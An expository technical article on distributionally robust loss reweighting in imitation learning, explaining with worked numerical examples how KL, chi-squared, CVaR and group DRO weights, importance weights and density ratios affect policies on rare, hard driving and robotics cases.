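# Distributionally robust loss reweighting in imitation learning and its effect on rare hard cases

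## Why does ordinary imitation learning neglect rare situations?

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by copying recordings of an expert. Engineers use it for robot arms and self-driving cars, and training a language model on human text is a special case of it. A demonstration is a recorded situation together with the action the expert took in it. A policy is the rule the machine learns for choosing an action in each situation. Distributionally robust reweighting changes this training to give more influence to the demonstrations a policy copies badly, in the hope that the policy will behave better in the rare and difficult situations that ordinary training neglects.

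That usual method is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as a prediction problem: given the situation, predict what the expert did. Take $N$ demonstrations, write $s_i$ for the $i$-th situation and $a_i$ for the expert's action there, and let $\pi_\theta$ be a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$ (in practice, the numbers inside a neural network). A loss $\ell$ scores each prediction. It may be 0 for a match and 1 for a miss, or the squared difference between two steering angles, or the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. Behaviour cloning looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

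$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

This is called empirical risk minimisation or, more plainly, average-loss training. It gives each of the $N$ demonstrations a weight of $1/N$, whatever the demonstration shows.

Suppose a driving log contains 10,000 moments, and the driver brakes in 100 of them. A policy that never brakes but matches the driver in every other moment is 99% accurate. A second policy brakes correctly all 100 times but gets 2% of the ordinary moments wrong, for example by accelerating where the driver coasted. It makes 198 errors, so it is 98.02% accurate. Minimizing the average 0-or-1 loss therefore favors the policy that never brakes over the one that brakes correctly.

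The same arithmetic holds for any mixture. If the demonstrations are sorted into kinds, where kind $j$ has share $\rho_j$ of the data and average loss $L_j$, then the overall average loss is $L = \sum_j \rho_j L_j$. Since losses are never negative, $L_j \le L/\rho_j$, as Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) observe in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*. An average loss of 0.01 guarantees a loss of about 0.01 or less on the ordinary 99% of the log, but only a loss of 1 or less on the braking 1%, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

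Rare situations make up an even smaller share of real driving. For *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of unusual driving from the robotaxi company Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) automatically searched 6,391,012 miles of logs for rare events. The search selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the driving. The events in the dataset include a falling scooter and a flock of birds. The share depends on Waymo's search criteria, so 0.03% is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

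Rarity also makes learning noisy. Each training step uses a random batch of demonstrations, and if 0.03% of samples are rare cases, only about 7% of batches of 256 contain even one. Liu and Feng (2022) analyze the variance of the training step in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They assume that ordinary driving contributes nothing, on average, to the step that would improve safety, and that the typical size of a sample's contribution is the same for ordinary and critical events. The variance is then at least $1/\rho$ times what it would be with the ordinary samples' contributions set to zero, where $\rho$ is the share of samples that are critical events. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger. The first assumption is strong, since a policy does learn how to drive from ordinary driving, but it seems right that rarity increases the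 variance.

### Rare, hard, dangerous and mislabelled

Phrases like "difficult cases" easily conflate four properties of a demonstration, and the loss is good evidence about only one of them.

A demonstration is rare when the situation it shows makes up little of the data. In nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, 88% of the scenarios took place by day, so *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) counts night driving as long-tail data. But driving on a straight, empty road at night may be easy to imitate, so we can't tell from the loss on a sample whether it is rare.

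Hard demonstrations here are those the policy copies badly, so they have high loss by definition. Parekh and colleagues contrast a robot that must throw a ball at a moving target with one that drops the ball into a large bin. Even with equal weight on both, the throw may well keep the higher loss. Hardness also depends on the policy and the stage of training, so a bigger network or a longer run can make a hard case easy without any change in the data.

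An ordinary imitation loss doesn't account for how dangerous an error is. A steering error of two degrees has the same squared loss in an empty car park as it has beside a cyclist, where it is much more dangerous. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, instead measure how much a wrong action worsens the outcome even if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. An ordinary loss can also penalise a safe action. Xu and colleagues note that the standard distance error compares a planned path with the one path the driver happened to take, though several may be reasonable. A car that safely passed the falling scooter on the left would get a large error if the driver had gone right.

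Finally, the recorded action may be wrong. In an example from Parekh and colleagues, a demonstrator moves the robot arm to the right although the object is on the left. A policy that has learned the task will predict a different action, so it will have a high loss on this demonstration, just as it would on a hard but correct one. Giving the demonstration extra weight then trains the policy to make the same mistake. If the network is large enough to memorise the bad demonstration, the loss on it falls to zero and can no longer be used to detect the error.

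A method that uses only losses finds hard cases, and it finds rare or dangerous ones only to the extent that they are also hard. Rare cases are often hard because fitting some demonstrations can worsen the policy's fit to others.

### Why demonstrations compete

A policy that copied actions perfectly in every situation would have no rare-case problem, and reweighting could not improve it. Each of its losses would be zero, so their weighted sum would also be zero, the lowest possible value, for any positive weights $w_i$.

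Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that several popular simulated benchmarks are close to this limit in practice. With 25 recorded expert runs, plain behaviour cloning scored 5,349 on Walker2d, a simulated walking task, where the expert scored 5,496. On HalfCheetah, it scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487. It did worse on a four-legged task called Ant, with 3,353 against 4,186, though the scores there varied a lot. On tasks like Walker2d and HalfCheetah, alternatives to behaviour cloning have little room to show a gain.

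Elsewhere something runs short. Take capacity first, and imagine a policy so crude that it cannot tell a clear road from a road with a half-hidden pedestrian, and must use one brake pressure $b$ for both. The expert applies 0 on the clear road, which makes up 99% of the data, and 1 for the pedestrian. The average squared loss is

$$0.99\,b^2 + 0.01\,(1-b)^2,$$

which is smallest at $b = 0.01$. The car touches the brake at 1% of full pressure and hits the pedestrian. With equal total weight on the two situations the best value becomes $b = 0.5$, and the car now half-brakes on every clear road. The weights have moved the error from one place to another without removing it. Only a policy that can tell the two roads apart removes it.

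Limited data has a less direct effect. A large network may reproduce all five recorded near-misses exactly and still fail on a sixth, and weighting the five more heavily only repeats the same examples. To prevent memorising, engineers restrain the network by penalising large parameters or stopping the training early. The restrained network again cannot fit everything, so fitting common situations better can mean fitting rare ones worse.

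Early stopping matters because a policy tends to learn the patterns shared by most of the data first. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from dogs, with weight ratios between the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the networks' predictions. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of test images labelled "dog". A penalty on large parameters preserved some of the effect, but dropout, another common regularization method, did not.

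Even if the effect of reweighting fades with long training, ordinary training may end while the weights still make a difference. The language model BERT needed more than 100 passes over its data before its predictions under the more extreme weights settled, and the usual practice is to stop after three or four. These experiments were on classifying images and text, so they don't show how quickly the effect fades for a robot policy.

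### How small errors compound

A policy's actions affect the inputs it gets next, unlike a wrong answer in the cat-and-dog task, which has no effect on the next photograph. If a driving policy drifts slightly to the left of where the expert would have driven, it gets a view of the road that the demonstrations hardly contain, predicts worse there, and drifts further.

The neglect of rare situations is a case of covariate shift, in which the situations met in use differ from those in training while the right action in each stays the same. Spencer and colleagues describe a car learning to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who braked a moment ago is nearly always braking now, so the policy learns to rely on its own last action. If the car then brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

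Ross and colleagues give the classic bound. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in situations drawn from the expert's own driving, its total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. This is because the policy has $T$ chances to err, and each error can affect up to $T$ steps. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 10, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only one step. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the policy, has the expert give the right action for the situations it reaches, and adds these answers to the training data.

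*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic growth is avoidable. The guaranteed bound on the gap to the expert grows only in proportion to $T$ when the expert is deterministic, training uses the logarithmic loss, the same policy applies at every step, and the set of policies under consideration includes the expert's own. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) finds that when the set does not include the expert's policy, training on a sum of per-step losses can magnify the unavoidable error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

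With continuous actions, such as steering angles or motor torques, the worst case is even more severe. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct systems in which small disturbances die out by themselves. Even so, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone has a larger error when run in these systems than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth, as can plain behaviour cloning if the expert's data are spread widely enough. The result concerns systems built to be hard, and in Foster and colleagues' tests on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, the gap between the learned policy and the expert did not grow with task length.

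How often a rare situation appears in the data can be a poor guide to how often it will come up in use. A good driver seldom has to recover from a drift towards the kerb, so recoveries are rare in the recordings, but an imperfect copy of that driver will need them often. Giving more weight to the few recoveries in the data could help, but if there are none, someone has to collect more data.

### What an importance weight is

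When the distribution of situations in use (the target distribution) differs from the training distribution in a known way, importance weighting can correct for the difference exactly. The importance weight of a situation $s$ is $w(s) = q(s)/p(s)$, where $q(s)$ is its probability under the target distribution and $p(s)$ is its probability under the training distribution.

In the log described earlier, 99% of moments are ordinary and 1% require braking. Suppose the car will work in a busy city centre, where 10% of moments require braking. The weight of a braking moment is then $0.10/0.01 = 10$, and that of an ordinary moment is $0.90/0.99$, or about 0.91. A policy that never brakes has a loss of 0 on ordinary moments and 1 on braking moments, so its plain average loss on the log is 0.01. Its weighted average loss is $0.99 \times 0.91 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 10 \times 1 = 0.10$, which is exactly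 its error rate in the city centre, calculated without recording any driving there.

These weights depend only on how common each situation is in the two places, not on the loss, so a braking moment has weight 10 whether the policy handles it well or badly. The training data must also include some braking, because otherwise the formula divides by zero.

The larger obstacle is knowing the target distribution. In imitation learning, this distribution depends partly on the policy's own actions, which help determine the situations it meets, so it changes whenever the policy does. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, can estimate the weights with the help of a simulator, but often there is no simulator and no agreed forecast of where the policy will have to work. Distributionally robust optimisation doesn't require a single known target. It minimises the policy's average loss under the worst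 distribution in a stated set of plausible ones.

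## How does a worst-case objective turn losses into weights?

To state distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) as a formula, write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the policy's loss on demonstration $i$ and $w_i$ for that demonstration's weight. The weights are never negative, and they average 1 over the $N$ demonstrations. Training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

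A worst-case objective is usually described as a game between the policy and an imaginary adversary. Given the current losses, the adversary picks the weights that make the weighted loss as large as possible, and the policy then adjusts to reduce it. The adversary must pick from the uncertainty set $\mathcal{W}$, where each choice of weights defines a different distribution over the demonstrations. Unlike exact importance weights, these weights depend on the losses, so a demonstration loses its extra weight once the policy copies it better.

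If a policy has a loss of 0.1 on eight of ten demonstrations, 0.5 on the ninth and 2.0 on the tenth, its mean loss is 0.33. When the weights only have to be nonnegative and average 1, the adversary gives the hardest demonstration a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 0. The worst-case loss is then 2.0, and the other nine demonstrations have no influence on training.

The uncertainty set therefore has to limit how far the weights move from 1. One way is a constraint, which sets a maximum distance called the radius. Another is a penalty, which subtracts $\lambda$ times the distance from the adversary's score. The number $\lambda$ is called the temperature, and a high value keeps the weights close to 1. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use duality to convert one form into the other. The worst-case loss within radius $\rho$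 equals the smallest value, over all $\lambda \ge 0$, of the penalised worst-case loss plus $\lambda\rho$. A fixed radius thus corresponds to a temperature that changes as the losses change.

### Exponential weights

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance from uniform weights as $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i \log w_i$, which is zero when every weight is 1. With this penalty, the adversary maximises

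$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w_i\,\ell_i - \lambda\, w_i \log w_i\big)$$

while keeping the average weight at 1. Attach a multiplier $\eta$ to that condition and set the derivative with respect to $w_i$ to zero, which gives $\ell_i - \lambda(\log w_i + 1) - \eta = 0$. So $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, and $\eta$ only sets the overall scale:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}.$$

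At temperature 1, the eight easy demonstrations each get a weight of 0.62, and the other two get 0.92 and 4.13. The weighted loss is 0.92. Substituting the weights into the penalised objective gives $\lambda \log\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\big)$, which is 0.58 here because the adversary's penalty subtracts 0.34 from the weighted loss.

The weight of the demonstration with loss 0.5 falls, even though its loss is above the mean. Under this formula, a demonstration gains weight only if its loss exceeds the penalised value, which the single loss of 2.0 has pulled up to 0.58. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the hardest demonstration's weight to 8.1, or 81% of the total.

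### Linear weights

A gentler choice is the chi-squared divergence, which Levy and colleagues define as $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2$. The same steps now give $\ell_i - \lambda(w_i - 1) - \eta = 0$, and since weights can't be negative,

$$w_i = \max\Big(0,\ 1 + \frac{\ell_i - \eta}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ takes the value that makes the weights average 1. As long as no weight reaches zero, $\eta$ is simply the mean loss. At temperature 1 the weights are $1 + (0.1 - 0.33) = 0.77$, then 1.17 and 2.67. The weighted loss is 0.65, and after the penalty it is 0.49.

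In this range the weighted loss equals the mean plus the variance of the losses divided by $\lambda$ (here $0.33 + 0.32$), so training penalizes uneven losses as well as high ones. Below a temperature of 0.23, the weights of the easy demonstrations are zero and $\eta$ must rise above the mean. At 0.2, for example, the weights are 0, 1.25 and 8.75. Some definitions of the divergence omit the factor of ½, which halves the tilt of the weights at the same $\lambda$, so temperatures from different papers aren't directly comparable.

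### Equal weight on the worst fraction

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps each weight instead of using a penalty. For the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the cap is $1/\alpha$. The adversary maximizes the weighted loss by giving the highest losses the maximum weight until the total weight runs out. For the worst 20%, the cap is 5, so the two hardest demonstrations get weight 5 each and the rest get 0. The robust loss is the mean of their losses, 0.5 and 2.0, which is 1.25. For the worst 15%, the hardest demonstration gets the maximum weight of 6.67, and the next hardest gets the remaining 3.33.

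CVaR gives a loss of 0.5 the same weight as a loss of 2.0 if both are in the worst fraction. It gives easy demonstrations zero weight, so the policy can get worse at them until they enter the worst fraction. Some engineers train only on the few highest losses in each batch. As Levy and colleagues point out, this is essentially CVaR with weights computed from the batch.

### Weights on groups

An adversary who can reweight every demonstration separately may settle on a distribution that would never arise. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, restrict the adversary to groups that an engineer has defined in advance, such as day and night driving. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$, and the group weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1, group DRO solves

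$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average is never larger than its largest term. Jumping to the worst group at every step makes training unstable, though, so the algorithm moves the group weights gradually. It multiplies each by an exponential of the group's loss and rescales them to sum to 1:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_{h}\, e^{\eta_q L_{h}}}.$$

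This update is exponentiated-gradient ascent with step size $\eta_q$, and it added less than 5% to the running time in Sagawa and colleagues' tests.

Suppose the eight easy demonstrations took place by day and the two harder ones at night, so the group losses are 0.1 and 1.25. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts each group's weight at its share of the data, here 0.8 and 0.2. With a step size of 1, one update changes these to 0.56 and 0.44. If the losses stayed the same, the next two updates would raise the night weight to 0.71 and then 0.89, and it would eventually approach 1. No penalty limits this growth, so repeating the update has the same effect as lowering the temperature of exponential weights. In practice, the night loss falls as the policy improves, and the weights settle where the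 worst groups have equal losses, if the policy can reach such a point.

The following table gives the weight per demonstration, relative to uniform, for each choice.

| Objective | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 2.0 | Weighted loss | Robust loss, net of any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| KL penalty, temperature 1 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 4.13 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Chi-squared penalty, temperature 1 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 2.67 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
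| CVaR, worst 20% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Group DRO after one update | 0.70 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Group DRO in the limit | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The rows in this table use the same policy but different adversaries, so a lower robust loss doesn't mean a better method.

How well group DRO works depends on how the groups are chosen. If the hardest demonstration is moved to the day group and an easy one to the night group, the group losses become 0.34 and 0.30. The robust loss is then barely above the plain mean, and the hardest demonstration's weight cannot exceed 1.25 because it shares its group with seven easy ones.

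### One training step

With KL weights at temperature 1, and the ten demonstrations as the whole dataset, a training step runs as follows.

1. Run the policy on the demonstrations and compute the ten losses.
2. Compute the weights from those losses: 0.62, 0.92 and 4.13.
3. Compute the gradient of each loss, which is the direction in parameter space that increases it fastest. Multiply each gradient by its weight and average them.
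4. Move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

We can treat the weights as constants in step 3, even though they depend on the parameters, because the adversary has already chosen them to maximise the penalised objective, so a small change in them has no first-order effect on it. Differentiating $\lambda \log\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\big)$ directly gives the same weighted average.

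The hardest demonstration now carries 41% of the total weight instead of 10%. If the step lowers its loss from 2.0 to 1.5 and doesn't change the other losses, its weight falls from 4.13 to 2.99 in the next step, whereas a hand-set weight would stay at 4.13.

### Computing the weights from a small batch

Engineers normally compute the losses, and usually the weights, only on each training step's random batch. This is harmless for average-loss training, because the batch average is an unbiased estimate of the average over the full dataset, but not for DRO, where the adversary can only weight examples in the batch.

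If the objective is again CVaR of the worst 20%, and batches of five are drawn with replacement from the ten demonstrations, the worst 20% of a batch is its single highest loss. The hardest demonstration appears in 41% of batches, and 33% of batches contain only easy demonstrations. The highest loss averages 0.98 across batches, below the true CVaR of 1.25. With batches of one, it would average 0.33, and training would minimize the average loss.

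Levy and colleagues prove that the error always has this sign, so small batches make the objective less robust on average than intended. Up to a constant factor, the error for CVaR is at most $B \min\{1, 1/\sqrt{\alpha n}\}$, where $n$ is the batch size and $B$ is the largest possible loss. For the chi-squared penalty, it is at most about $B^2/(\lambda n)$, which shrinks faster as batches grow. When they trained linear models to classify digits and photographs, the error was negligible even with batches of about ten.

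Very rare cases are much harder. If the target is the 0.03% of driving that Waymo's search found, then $\alpha n$ is about 0.08 for a batch of 256, and the bound on the gap is $B$, which guarantees nothing. In the many batches without a rare case, the extra weight goes to whichever ordinary moment has the highest loss.

Group DRO gets around this by carrying its group weights over from one batch to the next, so a night-driving group keeps its weight through batches that contain no night driving. Levy and colleagues also analyse an estimator that corrects the bias by occasionally drawing a much larger batch, but its steps varied so much that plain small batches worked better in practice.

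The formula for KL weights divides by an average taken over the batch, so a batch of five easy demonstrations gives each a weight of 1, when the full data would give 0.62. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the division. Minimising the average of $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$ has the same solution as minimising its logarithm, and a batch gives an unbiased estimate of the average's gradient. However, the overall size of the steps then varies with the losses.

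### Weighting and resampling

Engineers can apply a weight of 4.13 by multiplying the demonstration's gradient by 4.13 each time they sample it, or by sampling the demonstration 4.13 times as often and leaving its gradient unchanged. The average step is the same because both methods give the sum of $\frac{w_i}{N}\nabla \ell_i$ over the dataset.

However, single steps can differ a lot between weighting and resampling. With weighting, the hardest demonstration is absent from 59% of batches of five and has a large effect when it appears, whereas resampling includes it at least once in 93% of batches. Resampling therefore gives steadier progress on rare cases. Sagawa and colleagues chose it for their hand-set baseline, citing a study that found it more effective.

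Resampling is difficult in practice for DRO because drawing hard demonstrations more often requires knowing which ones are hard before running the policy on them. The program must store a probability for every demonstration and update it as the policy changes. Kumar and colleagues note that this is burdensome for large datasets, and awkward when training randomly alters the images each time. With only a handful of groups, the probabilities are easy to store and update.

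### When would fixed weights do as well?

If DRO ends up at some final set of weights, perhaps engineers could use those weights from the start and skip the adversary. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, work out when this is possible. With finitely many groups and differentiable group losses, at any local minimum of the DRO problem, the average loss of some fixed mixture of the groups has zero gradient. If no mixture of the group gradients were zero, some direction would lower every group's loss at once. A small step in that direction would also lower the worst loss, so the point could not be a minimum. They extend the result to infinite families of distributions under extra conditions.

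For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum, so the DRO solution also minimizes the average loss on the right mixture. For example, the crude car that had to use one brake pressure $b$ for two roads has a loss of $b^2$ on the clear road and $(1-b)^2$ on the road with the pedestrian. The larger of these losses is smallest at $b = 0.5$, which equal total weight also gave.

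Equal weights work there only because the two losses have the same scale. Multiplying the pedestrian loss by four moves the DRO solution to $b = 0.67$, where both losses are 0.44. To reproduce this solution, a mixture must put two thirds of the weight on the clear road. Equal weights would give $b = 0.8$ and a clear-road loss of 0.64. So the right weights exist, but finding them generally requires solving the DRO problem first, as Sagawa and colleagues also argue.

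Their experiments compared average-loss training, fixed weights that gave every group equal influence, and group DRO, with the same search over regularisation settings for each. On photographs of birds, accuracy on the worst group was 63.7% with average-loss training, 88.0% with fixed weights and 91.4% with group DRO, so the fixed weights achieved most of the gain. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the figures in the same order were 66.4%, 64.8% and 77.7%. The fixed weights did worse there than no weights, apparently because they overemphasised the rare group.

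The equivalence fails when the loss is not convex, as in any deep network. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter $v$ and two groups, whose losses are $\tanh(1+v)$ and $\tanh(1-v)$ plus a tiny term that keeps the minimum at a finite $v$. The worst loss is smallest at $v = 0$, where both losses are 0.76. This DRO solution is a local maximum of the equally weighted loss, and no other fixed weights make it a minimum. At $v = 3$ the losses are about 1.00 and −0.96, so their average is close to zero, and training on the average loss would sacrifice one group to the other.

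They suspect this matters little for large networks, which seem to spend training in regions with hardly any downward curvature, but they say this needs more evidence. Standard DRO algorithms also take downhill steps on a weighted loss, so they too would miss a solution like $v = 0$. I think the bigger practical problem with fixed weights is that nobody knows them in advance.

Conversely, any local minimum of any fixed mixture is also a local minimum of some DRO problem, provided that we subtract a suitable constant $r_g$ from each group's loss before comparing groups. These calibration constants determine which group counts as worst, so choosing them matters as much as choosing weights. Suppose the night demonstrations in the ten-sample example came from a faulty camera, and no policy can get their loss below 1.2. Plain group DRO would train almost entirely on night driving to reduce the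 night loss by at most 0.05. If the best achievable loss by day is 0.02, then subtracting each group's best loss leaves 0.05 for night and 0.08 for day, and the weight moves to day driving. This difference between the policy's loss and a reference model's loss is called the excess loss.

### Large networks and recent optimisers

Neither DRO nor fixed weights have much effect once a network fits all its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 1,387 of 162,770 examples. With standard settings, average-loss training and group DRO both fitted nearly every training photograph, and both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of test photographs. With a penalty on large parameters strong enough to prevent this close fit, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for average-loss training.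 Average accuracy was 93.5% for group DRO and 95.8% for average-loss training.

Kumar and colleagues designed their method, RGD, to improve general accuracy with a very small change to ordinary training. It uses the weight $e^{\min(\ell_i,\tau)/(\tau+1)}$, where the cap $\tau$ limits the influence of outliers. The exponent is always below 1, so no demonstration can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of one with zero loss. With $\tau = 1$, the hardest of the ten demonstrations gets only 1.6 times the weight of an easy one, compared with 6.7 times for the uncapped weights at temperature 1.

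On ImageNet, a large photograph-classification benchmark, RGD raised accuracy from 78.4% to 79.1%, while two earlier KL methods without the cap did slightly worse than average-loss training. Kumar and colleagues also measured accuracy on hard cases, using tasks in which a model learns to tell 20 handwritten characters apart after seeing one example of each. With RGD, accuracy on the worst tenth of these tasks rose from 84.3% to 86.6%, and accuracy over all tasks from 91.3% to 93.0%.

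Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, argue that most earlier DRO optimisers are poorly suited to deep networks. Many use plain gradient steps, whereas engineers usually train networks with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Many also need a pass through a whole group to compute its loss. Methods that immediately set the weights to their exact exponential values can put too much weight on high losses early on, when losses may be high only because training has just begun.

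The ALSO optimiser trains the network with Adam and updates the loss weights gradually, using estimates from ordinary batches. It resembles group DRO with an added KL penalty. If the losses stayed constant, ALSO's weights would converge to the exponential weights for its temperature, whereas group DRO would eventually put all the weight on the worst group.

ALSO's objective multiplies each group's weight by the group's total loss, up to a constant, whereas group DRO uses the average loss. This makes no difference when groups are similar in size, but it can shift weight away from rare cases. If 1% of a log has an average loss of 1 and the other 99% has an average loss of 0.1, the common group has about ten times the total loss, so the adversary shifts weight towards it. Anyone using ALSO to protect a small group would have to rescale the losses first.

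Feoktistov and colleagues compared ALSO with Adam-based average-loss training, fixed weights and four DRO methods on 14 datasets of tabular records, such as weather measurements and insurance data. ALSO had the best mean score on 11 of them, though often by a small margin. On the weather data, its typical error was 1.493, against 1.521 for average-loss training. On predicting delivery times, it was 0.5513 against 0.5519, a difference within the variation between runs. These scores cover whole test sets, so any improvement could have come from ordinary cases rather than hard ones.

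A test of ALSO on an artificially unbalanced image dataset is more relevant to rare cases. The researchers removed up to 98% of the training images in half the classes and tested on balanced data. ALSO did best, and its advantage was clearest when the intact half had at least 30 times as many images as the reduced half. None of these tests involved a policy whose actions affect what it sees next.

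## How far may the weights depart from exact importance weights?

Robust weights depend on the policy's current losses, so nothing ties them to the situations the policy will meet in use. Exact importance weights do have that tie. If $\ell(s)$ is the policy's expected loss in situation $s$, the weight $w(s) = q(s)/p(s)$ makes the average over the training distribution $p$ equal the average over the target distribution $q$:

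$$\mathbb{E}_p[w\,\ell] = \sum_s p(s)\,\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}\,\ell(s) = \sum_s q(s)\,\ell(s) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ell].$$

This holds under covariate shift, where $\ell(s)$ is the same in both distributions, as long as the training distribution covers every situation in the target. For continuous situations, such as camera images, the sums become integrals and $w$ is a ratio of probability densities, called a density ratio.

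In practice someone has to estimate the ratio. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) splits the resulting error into bias and random fluctuation. Mistakes in the ratio cause the bias, which remains however many demonstrations there are. Very uneven weights cause the fluctuation, because they let a few demonstrations dominate the average.

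### Which target should an imitator use?

The demonstrations already follow the expert's state-visitation frequencies. If those frequencies are the target, every exact importance weight is 1 and the method is ordinary behaviour cloning.

A second candidate is how often the learner itself visits each situation, which changes with the policy. An engineer can instead choose a deployment mix, such as the city centre where 10% of moments require braking. That mix stays fixed during training, but it is only a forecast and doesn't account for the learner drifting into situations that the expert avoided.

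Spencer and colleagues designed ALICE for the learner's own frequencies. Write $\rho^t_{\pi^*}(s)$ for the probability that the expert is in situation $s$ at step $t$, and $\rho^t_{\hat\pi}(s)$ for the learner's probability. ALICE's density-ratio loss at step $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\left[\frac{\rho^t_{\hat\pi}(s)}{\rho^t_{\pi^*}(s)}\;\ell\big(\pi(s),a\big)\right].$$

The ratio depends on the policy that the loss is supposed to train. One way to avoid this circularity is to train a separate policy for each step. The situations at step 5 depend only on the policies for steps 1 to 4, so a program can run those four in a simulator, estimate the ratio, and then train the fifth. For a single policy that acts at every step, ALICE alternates between running the current policy in the simulator and retraining on the weighted losses from all rounds so far.

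The guarantee assumes that the learner visits no situation more than $C$ times as often as the expert does. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If a behaviour-cloned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's situations, its extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $\min(TCu\epsilon,\ T^2\epsilon)$. The proof adds up the harm from the learner's actions in the situations it visits. Switching to the expert's situations multiplies each term by the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's, which is at most $C$. With $T = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.001$, $C = 10$ and $u = 1$, the bound is 1, compared with 10 without a limit on that ratio.

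For ALICE, the bound is $Tu(\epsilon_w + \gamma)$, where $\epsilon_w$ is the weighted loss and $\gamma$ measures the error in the estimated ratio. With $\epsilon_w = 0.001$ and a perfect ratio, the bound is 0.1. The comparison slightly favors ALICE, because the same policy's weighted loss can be up to $C$ times its unweighted loss. ALICE gains only if training on the weighted loss finds a better policy that makes its unavoidable errors in situations it rarely visits.

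The bound is also sensitive to errors in the ratio estimate. An error of $\gamma = 0.01$ raises it from 0.1 to 1.1, which is worse than the bound of 1 for plain behaviour cloning. Spencer and colleagues define $\gamma$ as a limit on the average signed error, in which overestimates in some situations can cancel underestimates in others even though the harm they cause does not cancel. The argument requires a limit on the average absolute error, which is harder to keep small. Spencer and colleagues tested only behaviour cloning, so their experiments don't show whether ALICE helps in practice.

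### Why exact weights are often unusable

Estimating a density ratio requires samples from both the training and target distributions. For example, the method in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) needs unlabelled situations from each. A robot has no samples from the target distribution before its first day in a new building.

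The ratio is undefined or infinite where the expert never went, and even a ratio that is finite everywhere may have no upper limit. Liu and colleagues give the example of a training distribution that is uniform between 0 and 1 and a target with density $-\log x$. Their ratio is also $-\log x$, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0. They point out that most theory on importance weighting assumes the ratio is either bounded or known exactly.

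Large ratios make the weighted average unreliable for any single log well before they become infinite, even though the average is right over many logs. Suppose that rare events make up 0.03% of a driving log, as in Waymo's search, and 10% of the target. Each rare moment then has an exact weight of 333. A log of 10,000 moments contains three of them on average, but about one log in 20 contains none, so its weighted average omits rare events entirely. About one log in 12 contains six or more, which gives rare events at least twice the influence they should have.

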